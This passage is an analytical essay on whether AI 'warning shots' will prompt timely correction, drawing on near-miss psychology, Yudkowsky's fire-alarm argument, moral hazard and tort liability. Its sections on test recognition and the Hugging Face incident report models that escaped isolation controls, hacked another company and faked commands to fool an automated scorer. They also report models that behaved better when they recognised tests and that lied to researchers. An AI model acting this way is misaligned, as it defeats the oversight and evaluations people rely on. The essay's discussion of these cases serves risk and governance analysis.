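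The participants in these experiments mostly faced imaginary choices, and evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, and Hurricane Fran, which followed later that year. The study found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha had made residents ignore the warning about Fran. The experiments also concern disasters avoided by luck, and Tinsley and colleagues exclude those averted by a heroic last-minute effort. Their results therefore don't directly apply when a company's staff detect a dangerous model and shut it down.

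Organisations can get better at recognising near misses. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that staff recognised more near misses when the agency put safety above other goals and stressed the importance of the project. This is worrying for AI companies in a race, where speed competes with safety. Tinsley accepts that bad leadership is sometimes why organisations ignore near misses, but she thinks more basic psychology also contributes.

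### Having a plan before the accident

People who expect an accident to be decisive usually conclude that plans for responding to it must be ready beforehand. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that when governments get a chance to change policy, they often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. If the only finished proposal is a fund for AI-powered cyber defence, governments will probably respond to a cyber disaster by creating that fund.

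Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for them. The plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Procedures in nuclear safety and public health developed over decades of incidents, and Mengesha doubts that there will be as much time with AI.

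Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends preparing automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes, for accidents in which systems interact too fast for people to follow. He argues that they could be put in place now with little political difficulty. An AI that deliberately resists control would require harsher steps, such as shutting down networks, and governments would need to decide in advance who may order them.

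Mengesha expects companies to resist the registry's fixed triggers, which would limit their freedom to respond as they see fit. He also describes preparation as a public good that everyone would like someone else to provide, which is the same collective action problem the accident was supposed to solve. He therefore suggests asking for less. Companies might disclose their plans before they would agree to be bound by them, and disclosure alone would let each company see what the others intend to do.

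Predicting that governments will wait for harm is different from advising them to wait, and Dario Amodei came closer to advising it. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes him as saying that much more significant action might one day be warranted but "will depend on stronger evidence" of imminent, concrete danger. He also wanted the evidence to be specific enough to design effective rules. This is a serious argument, since a law written before anyone has seen a failure may guard against the wrong one.

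The objection to waiting for a visible accident is that people may die in it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that Covid-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have still done surprisingly little about cheap protections such as stockpiles of masks and cleaner indoor air. A country that waits could therefore suffer a disaster and still not reform. It would also have to decide how much harm is enough to justify action. In California, a developer must file a report when harm reaches the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but that duty doesn't require it to slow down.

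## The case that the alarm will come too late or not at all

Waiting for an accident can work only if one comes in time and people understand what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that either will happen. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*).

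If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the underlying risk is about as high as it could be, and by Pichai's reasoning humanity should unite against it. But they think people could reach the point of no return while still arguing about whether there is any danger. Yudkowsky made much of this argument eight years earlier in an essay about why people ignore smoke.

### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned.

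According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and 75% of them reported it within four minutes. In the groups of three, the first person to notice took more than 20 seconds on average. Only 12% of the groups had reported the smoke after four minutes, and only three of the eight ever did, even when it filled the room. With the two actors present, one student in ten reported it. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the psychologists' description of the other nine, who coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

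If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in only 38%, so having company made people much less likely to act.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others are reacting. Because the others seem calm too, everyone concludes that there is no emergency. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, Latané and Darley also thought that people in a group feel less responsible because they assume someone else will act.

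Yudkowsky then argues that people leave a building when the fire alarm rings because the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too. They can then leave without looking foolish. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not remember any alarm he had heard that turned out to be a real fire. He thinks fear of embarrassment holds people back more than doubt about the fire does.

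He suggests a way for people to check whether they are hesitating over AI for the same reason. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, but feel too unsure to support a policy for dealing with it. He asks this person to imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees that the policy is the right response. If supporting it then feels easy, something other than the estimate was causing the hesitation.

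People who privately believe AI is dangerous may not act on that belief, which is a serious problem for Pichai's argument. Many executives and ministers could each be frightened by what they know about AI, see that their colleagues seem calm, and say nothing.

However, the experiment had only eight groups of three. Yudkowsky had read several replications and thought the effect was large, but he warned that psychology's replication problems might still affect it. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video footage from several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in during real fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. Both findings could be right, because a fight is easy to recognize, while smoke in a waiting room might come from a faulty heater. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on whether signs of danger from AI will stay ambiguous.

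A reader of the essay on LessWrong pointed out that people also obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. If training is much of the reason people respond, governments could practise responding to an agreed sign of danger from AI, even an imperfect one. Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment would still apply, since somebody would have to propose the drills before others thought them necessary.

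### Signs that people can explain away

Yudkowsky expected many warning signs from AI but no alarm. Whenever a machine does something impressive, people can conclude either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than they had thought. He thinks IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, mainly showed that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. He found AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more significant because its methods were more general. But he conceded that nobody could know whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

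Experts may be no better at judging how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the wording of the question changed the answer by decades. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

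However, the essay is about whether people will know that AGI is near, while Pichai was talking about whether they will know that it is dangerous. A serious accident could frighten people who have no opinion on when AGI will arrive.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. It will misbehave occasionally and ineptly, perhaps only in an artificial laboratory test, and its developer will have every incentive to play the episode down. They also think a superintelligence would not fail in a way that gave people a second chance, so any disaster that left time to respond would probably come from a much weaker system. Companies could then say the disaster had little to do with superintelligence. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, for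 instance, the model's developer might argue that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

Early warnings can also make later ones less effective. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They believe that the most easily alarmed person always raises a concern first, when the technology does not yet justify it. Others rightly dismiss the warning, then keep dismissing it out of habit as the technology improves. They think this has already happened with deception. OpenAI's o1 model and Anthropic's Claude lied to researchers testing them, and researchers grew used to such behaviour because the models posed no real threat.

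The writer Gwern makes a related complaint about the term "warning shot". He argues that in practice people use it for whatever event eventually convinces them, so they never count an event that should have convinced them but didn't. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little unless they say in advance what would qualify.

An attack in July 2026 was a much more serious warning than those laboratory incidents. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some people still doubted it. On 23 July, *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) linked to a commentary that asked whether the attack was really "a very bad marketing stunt". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that few people seemed ready to acknowledge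 its implications.

But the attack also made it easier for some people to speak out. A DT Next columnist heard Soares speak in May but decided not to write about it, because treating AI as a threat to human existence seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst. After the attack, the columnist wrote *Loss of control*. Soares said the attack might be a "big moment" for the world. Some industry leaders now speak openly too. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warns that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people may lose control of it.

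This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that the heads of major research groups would still be mocking such fears when AGI was almost complete. But he allowed that the signs might become blatant enough "very soon before the end" for people to discuss them without embarrassment. That qualification makes his prediction hard to test, because he could take silence as proof that no alarm is coming and open discussion as proof that it has come too late.

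### Progress that outpaces institutions

Even a warning that everyone believes is of little use if there isn't time to act on it. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. After t years, which is 3t doublings, it will have grown by a factor of

2^(3t).

That is an 8-fold increase after one year and a 64-fold increase after two. Treaties usually take longer than a year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature in 1968, long enough for a 32-fold increase at that rate. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, long enough for a roughly 4,000-fold increase. Neither period includes the earlier negotiations.

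The same arithmetic shows how early the alarm must come. If AI becomes dangerous once it can work for 64 days without help, and countries need two years to agree on a response, they must be alarmed by a system that can work alone for only a single day. Most people would find that system useful and see little reason to fear it. The longer countries need to respond, the weaker the system that must alarm them, which makes the problem of ambiguous signs worse.

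These figures are only illustrative. If capability doubled every eight months, it would increase 8-fold in two years rather than 64-fold. Progress could also slow, and a system that scores 64 times higher on some measure isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

Governments can also act without a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement to prevent superintelligence notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. A few governments could quickly disrupt supply by pressuring these three companies. But chips already in data centres would keep running, and competition would discourage any country from stopping alone.

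The agreement MIRI has drafted could work quickly once in force, but it might take a long time to reach. A country would have five days to answer questions about a suspected violation. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits on AI training immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. But MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the draft straight away. It suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up communication channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance. AI would continue to improve in the meantime.

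Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was fairly hopeful in 2019, concludes from the speed of progress that developers should probably slow down now. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures describes Christiano's reasoning. Christiano wants time to build the security, governance and risk management that people will need in order to stop later, when stopping matters most. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will do better than that, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

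More time would help only if institutions used it well, and Yudkowsky doubts they would. He proposes a "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution careless enough to make an obvious mistake is usually too careless to correct it after a disaster. His example is a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit password. A country competent enough to respond properly to a leak of a hundred million passwords would never have chosen such a system.

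Yudkowsky and Soares cite Covid-19 as evidence. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or infectious. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but think even a remote chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest work. They believe a ban would have done little harm because few scientists do this research. As of August 2025, the work continued with few restrictions worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

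NASA learned from the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced its probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that NASA could learn from the fire because it understood every part of a spacecraft that already nearly worked. When an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the fault in the same way, so they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. If this is right, Shah is too optimistic in hoping that researchers will find and fix the causes of small failures, even if they try hard.

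The law of continued failure is a rule of thumb with exceptions, though. For example, Congress ended its long deadlock over oil spills about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

### Systems that recognise a test

Developers test their systems for dangerous behaviour before release. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found that models sometimes recognised when they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use.

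Suppose, for example, that a system would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in only 1% of tests, and developers who ran 100 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the system could not recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.003%.

Pichai's argument works only if the evidence of danger grows along with the danger. But if more capable systems are better at recognising tests, the evidence could weaken as the systems become more dangerous. Training may also weaken the evidence. According to Wiblin's introduction, Christiano has found that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

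However, a system that recognises a test does not always behave well. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, partly to learn how to fool the program that was scoring them. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. The test did expose this alarming behaviour, though another company was attacked in the process.

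Developers can also monitor what a system does outside tests, including the reasoning it writes down as it works, but this helps only if the records are accurate. Outside investigators found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the July attack, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but the same trick could deceive a person reading the transcript.

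### Alarm in the pessimists' own plans

Optimists can also cite the Hugging Face attack in reply, because people detected it and worked out who was responsible. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in, and the company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, according to *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models the same month. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues more generally that the old assumption of no meaningful warning before a catastrophe now looks weaker.

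People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the models took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) adds that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the public learned only in August how serious the July attack had been. Detection came soon enough for a break-in at one company, but it would have been too slow against a system that could do irreversible harm within days.

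Sceptics can also point to the many predicted disasters that never happened. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's prediction that population growth would bring catastrophe, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. People who know this history may ignore an alarm because they doubt it, even if they don't worry about how they look to others. Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Lawfare's review identifies three questions that the book leaves open. One is what will happen before the first superhuman system, which includes the dispute about warnings.

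Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and their plan also depends on alarm producing coordination. They say *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is for a world whose leaders "have woken up" to the danger, and its preamble describes the signatories as "alarmed by the prospect" of everyone's death. In response to the objection that governments lack the will to act, MIRI's summary says that political will can appear suddenly. It suggests that this might happen because of an alarming crisis, a near miss, public pressure, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers.

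They therefore agree with Pichai that frightened people can coordinate, but not that rising risk will frighten people in time on its own. They want people to act on existing evidence, and they wrote the book to raise the alarm. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". According to the *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public might be ready to rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly.

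This hope is hard to reconcile with the law of continued failure. If institutions that ignored earlier warnings could not respond well to a later one, a clearer book would not help. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an exception when people have prepared. They point out that some American officials already wanted to topple the government of Iraq before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to justify doing so, though Iraq had little to do with them. They think a small disaster caused by a weak AI might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one.

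## The case that counting on society to correct course weakens the correction

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act now, but Pichai's prediction gives developers a reason to wait. If developers do less about safety because they expect governments, rivals or the public to step in, society will have a larger risk to reduce.

Counting on society to correct course can weaken the correction, a problem known as moral hazard. Optimists reply that nobody can insure against extinction, but the concern that led insurers to coin the term shows why that answer is incomplete.

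### From fire insurance to economics

Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces the term "moral hazard" to American fire insurance. The earliest use he found is in an underwriting guide first published in 1862, where it means the danger that people will have a motive to burn property down or let it burn. In 1867 the insurer Aetna told its agents to consider the moral hazard before anything else, and to ask whether an applicant had good habits, ran a profitable business, kept proper books or had been trying to sell out.

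Insurers looked for bad characters, but they also knew that a policy could tempt an honest person. If a shop's stock was unsaleable and the policy would pay its full value, the owner would profit from a fire. Aetna therefore insisted that a customer "should never make money by a loss".

Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economics in the 1960s. Economists dropped the judgements about character and kept only the incentive to take less care.

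Baker thinks economists exaggerate the effect. They assume that money fully makes up for the loss, that the insured person controls whether it happens, and that insurers do nothing to counter the incentive. These assumptions often fail, for instance when a machine that the employer chose injures a worker. The research he reviews suggests that insurance changes how people recover from a loss more than how hard they try to prevent it. For example, health insurance may not make people ill, but they go to the doctor more often when they have it.

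Money could not make up for an AI catastrophe, so the optimists are right that ordinary insurance is a poor comparison. But Pichai argues that somebody will prevent the disaster, rather than compensate developers afterward. A developer who expects this gains less from its own precautions, even if its executives fear for their lives. Baker's other two objections are also weaker here. A developer has a lot of control over how it trains and releases a model. An insurer can raise the premium on a risky building, whereas society charges developers nothing for its protection.

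### A precaution that stops being worthwhile

Suppose a firm would lose 100 in an accident, counting everything it cares about, including its executives' lives. The chance of an accident is 10%, and a precaution that costs 3 would cut it to 5%. The precaution lowers the firm's expected loss from 10 to 5, so it is worth 5 and the firm takes it.

Now suppose the firm believes that society will avert half of such accidents, perhaps because a regulator will order the model offline in time. The firm then expects to lose 5 without the precaution and 2.5 with it. The precaution saves only 2.5, which is less than it costs, so the firm drops it.

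The chance of harm then depends on how many accidents society really averts:

| Share of accidents society averts | Chance of harm with the precaution | Chance of harm without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| A fifth | 4% | 8% |
| Half | 2.5% | 5% |

If society averts only a fifth of the harm, the chance of harm is 8%. It would have been 4% if the firm had kept the precaution, and 5% if society had done nothing and the firm had known it would do nothing. Society's help can therefore leave the risk higher than no help would, if everyone overestimates it.

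A firm that skips a precaution because it expects society to prevent accidents can cancel out the benefit of society's efforts, even if it is right about them. If society does avert half of the accidents, the chance of harm without the precaution is 5%, so the public is no safer than if the firm had taken the precaution and society had done nothing.

In this example, the firm would drop the precaution only if it expected society to avert more than 40% of accidents, because 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3. It would keep a precaution that cost 1 even if it expected society to avert half. As a firm's trust in society grows, it would therefore drop expensive safeguards first, and delaying a profitable model for months is one of the most expensive.

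A developer might likewise trust a rival to do safety research, expecting to copy it. A government might trust the developers and decide it doesn't need a regulator. Each could then leave the work to the others.

### Help that a government cannot refuse

The firm in the example went wrong by expecting too much help. The economist James Buchanan described a problem that arises even when people expect exactly the help they get. In his Samaritan's dilemma, from a 1975 essay, a benevolent person would rather help someone in need than watch them suffer, whatever they did beforehand. Because the other person knows this, they have less reason to avoid needing help. As ProMarket explains, Buchanan thought that solving the problem took strategic courage, which means being willing to refuse help, though it is painful at the time, so that people stop relying on it.

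This kind of courage is hard to imagine in an AI emergency. If a model were about to kill thousands of people, no government would let it happen to teach the developer a lesson. Developers know this, so they would not believe a government that threatened not to step in. But a government can protect the public without protecting the company. It could shut down the model and then fine the developer, withdraw its permission to operate or prosecute its managers. Developers who expected these penalties would take less comfort in knowing that the government would step in.

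Banks pose a similar problem. Investors can expect a government to save a large bank, even if it has never promised to, because they see that the bank's collapse would hurt everyone. This is known as an implicit bailout. The Spectator's *Mind your language* quotes a description of Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, as "obsessed" in 2007 with the danger that rescuing one bank would encourage others to behave irresponsibly.

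An AI developer could also come to expect a bailout if hospitals, banks and armies depended on its models. A bailout would be useless after an extinction, so this expectation matters mainly for smaller accidents. But those accidents are supposed to teach developers to be careful, and developers have less reason to learn from them if the public pays for the damage.

### Losses larger than the company

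A firm may also neglect safety when it expects nobody to help. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms that could cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a court judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either takes everything they have. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

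In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the loss. Suppose the firm must pay for any accident it causes, but its assets, y, are smaller than L. If it cares only about its average costs, it will minimise x + p(x) × y instead. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and below some level it takes none.

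Suppose the loss of 100 in the earlier example now falls on other people, who can sue, and the firm owns only 50. The precaution then saves the firm 5% of 50, or 2.5, so it refuses to spend 3. The result is the same as before, even though the firm now expects no help from society. If it also believed society would avert half the accidents, the precaution would be worth only 1.25 to it.

How much a firm must own before it takes the precaution depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Our firm would take the precaution only if it owned at least 60, since 5% of 60 is 3. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so the precaution frees it from liability. Without the precaution, our firm faces a 10% chance of losing everything, so it would take the precaution if it owned at least 30. Shavell proves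 that, in general, the negligence rule keeps poorer firms careful. But a court can apply the rule only if it knows how much care was reasonable, which is hard to judge for a technology whose developers often can't explain its faults.

Shavell considers several remedies, including safety regulation, criminal penalties and making parent companies liable. A government could also force firms to buy insurance. This works well if the insurer can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly, but can make matters worse if it can't. Shavell imagines a power company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover from an insurer that cannot tell how well it trains its staff. Without the policy, the company would at least have had its own $200 million at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep out firms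 that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets. In AI, the requirements would favour the largest developers.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Tort law, under which people sue those who have harmed them, therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. He proposes that when a developer causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

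In an invented example, a way of releasing models has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100,000 from the accident and $1 million from the catastrophe. If courts charge the developer only for the accident, it ignores most of the danger. If they add $100 million in punitive damages to the $10 million, the developer's expected bill is 1% of $110 million, or $1.1 million, which equals the total expected loss.

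The calculation is easy only because the example supplies the odds of a catastrophe. A real court would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ enormously. A developer with less than $110 million would again be judgment-proof. Weil's wider scheme, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises, deals with this by requiring more liability insurance as models gain dangerous capabilities. It also relies on strict liability, so courts would not need to decide how much care was reasonable. But Shavell's warning still applies to insurers who cannot judge how careful their customers are.

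In a LessWrong discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer might train its models out of the small failures that lead to lawsuits but leave the underlying fault in place. Society would then lose the evidence it needs to react as Pichai expects. To address this, Weil proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the catastrophe are linked, so that developers gain most from fixing faults that could cause both.

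In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The judgment-proof problem, that developers can't pay damages greater than their assets, partly supports their view. A regulator can require a precaution before a model's release, whatever the developer owns, while a court usually has to wait until someone is harmed.

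### Evidence from roads and the climate

The arithmetic shows that trust in a rescuer can reduce care, but not how often it does. The most famous evidence comes from a 1975 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman compared American road deaths after the car safety rules of the 1960s with the number he would have expected from earlier patterns. He concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. In his view, drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully, and extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars.

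Peltzman's critics disputed the statistical model he used to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. Later research on American seat-belt laws found that they saved lives, with no clear rise in deaths outside the car. Drivers may take slightly more risks when they feel safer, but the evidence that this cancels out the whole benefit is weak.

Climate policy is a closer comparison, because the possible rescue would protect everyone from a shared danger. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, and carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air. Many people fear that the prospect of either will weaken efforts to cut emissions, an effect called mitigation deterrence.

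In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, which hid the experiment's purpose. Participants could then give money they had earned in the experiment to a climate charity, click on a climate petition, and say whether they supported a carbon tax.

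Of those who read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about ordinary measures and 14.8% of those who read about racism. Support for a carbon tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group, at 3.71 on a five-point scale against about 3.8 in the other two. None of the outcomes showed a statistically significant effect. The researchers could rule out a change of more than about five percentage points in the chance of donating, but a five-point drop from 15% would still mean losing a third of the donors.

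Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe the earlier research as mixed. One American experiment found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, though the size of the effect depended on how the text described the technology. Another study found that support for a carbon tax increased, and a German study found that people became more willing to invest in cutting emissions. Results for carbon removal were just as mixed.

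Larger and newer experiments mostly find little effect. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner (2023) showed messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they then supported a large environmental charity. The messages mostly neither discouraged nor motivated people, except when the messenger or framing was extreme. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also found no drop in average support for cutting emissions.

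In one experiment, the effect went the other way. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, players received 100 tokens and could spend some of them on reducing a loss that threatened the whole group. For the first five rounds, everyone played under the same rules and spent about 48 tokens on average. From the sixth round, some players could also use geoengineering after seeing how much their group had spent. They spent an average of 41 tokens on prevention, while players without the option spent about 33.

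The rules of the game may explain this result. Geoengineering was free, but too much of it was harmful, and the highest level any player chose applied to the whole group. Players used about 25% more than was best for the group. By spending more on prevention, they could reduce the need for geoengineering and the harm another player's choice might do to them.

This result may be the most useful one for AI. A developer may take less care to avoid an accident if it expects a gentle and competent rescue, and more care if it expects a frightened government to ban its products. Pichai doesn't say in his argument which kind of correction developers should expect.

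Worrying too much about moral hazard can also do damage. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, assigned some players to be policymakers and others to be citizens. Citizens kept contributing to prevention even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected citizens to stop, so they did not use it, and everyone ended up worse off. A government that refused to prepare for AI emergencies for fear of making developers careless could make the same mistake.

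None of these experiments involved a company with billions of dollars to gain from taking less care. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a policy brief on Wagner's website, calls the crowding-out of emissions cuts "clearly real" and warns that vested interests will use geoengineering as another excuse to do too little. This is compatible with the Facebook results, because an industry can exploit an argument that doesn't sway ordinary people. AI developers are more like an oil company than a student deciding whether to donate 30 pence.

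### When confidence leads to more care

Confidence in society can also make a precaution more valuable. In the example above, the precaution and society's response did the same job, so more of one made the other less useful. But suppose the firm could pay 3 for a monitoring system that detects half of all accidents in advance, and only a government can act on the warnings. With a 10% chance of an accident costing 100, the system is worth 0.5 if the government acts on one warning in ten and 4 if it acts on eight in ten, so the firm buys it only if it trusts the government to respond. Incident reports and research that informs regulators also achieve little if nobody acts on them.

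Despair can do more damage than confidence. Trusting society to avert half of all accidents reduced the value of the developer's original precaution from 5 to 2.5. If the developer is instead 90% sure that a rival's model will cause the same catastrophe whatever the developer does, the precaution is worth only a tenth of 5, or 0.5. A manager who believes that disaster is coming anyway may see no point in delaying a product, and a researcher may see no point in working on safety. Pichai was optimistic, but he also said that people must work very hard to make AI turn out well, and someone who thinks the problem can be solved has more reason to do that work.

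Confidence is therefore most dangerous when a developer treats society's response as a substitute for its own work. If it assumes that others will deal with a risk because the risk is high, it has a reason to do less. Confidence that others will respond if the developer shows them what it has found is less dangerous, because it gives the developer a reason to do more.

### What would show that developers rely on a rescue

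No evidence yet shows that an AI developer cut safety work because it expected society to step in. Developers have other reasons to cut it, such as pressure from competitors, lack of money or a belief that the danger is small, so no one could identify the reason from a cut in a safety budget alone.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence. A court case or official inquiry might uncover a memo in which managers rejected a test because they expected a regulator to catch the problem, or decided against a delay because they thought governments would slow the whole industry in time. One such memo would show that this reasoning occurs, but not that it is common.

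Researchers could also study how developers respond when the expected help changes. If a government set up a team to test models for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, researchers could see whether developers then spent less on testing for that danger than on testing for others. They would also have to check whether the developers' own tests had become unnecessary, because dropping tests that duplicated better government ones could save money without making anyone less safe.

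Looking at which safety work developers cut would help distinguish moral hazard from competition. A developer that relies on society would likely cut work it thinks others will do, such as searching for dangerous capabilities, and keep work only it can do, such as securing its own computers, while one that is simply in a hurry would likely cut whatever slows it down.

SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that it would be hard to tell, even in retrospect, whether geoengineering had weakened efforts to cut emissions, because nobody can observe the same world without it. Experiments can get around this by randomly assigning people to different conditions. Researchers could adapt the game that Cherry and colleagues used by letting one player earn more by taking risks with everyone's money, then varying how likely and how painful a rescue would be. If that player took more risks only when the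 rescue was likely and painless, governments would have a reason to make any rescue painful for the AI developer.

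## Can a forecast of disaster prevent the disaster?

A developer that takes less care because it expects a rescue makes the rescue harder. Pichai is counting on the opposite effect, that people will prevent a disaster because they expect it. Whether they would is an empirical question, but the argument also has logical problems that would remain even if everyone were sensible and well informed.

### Predictions that change what happens

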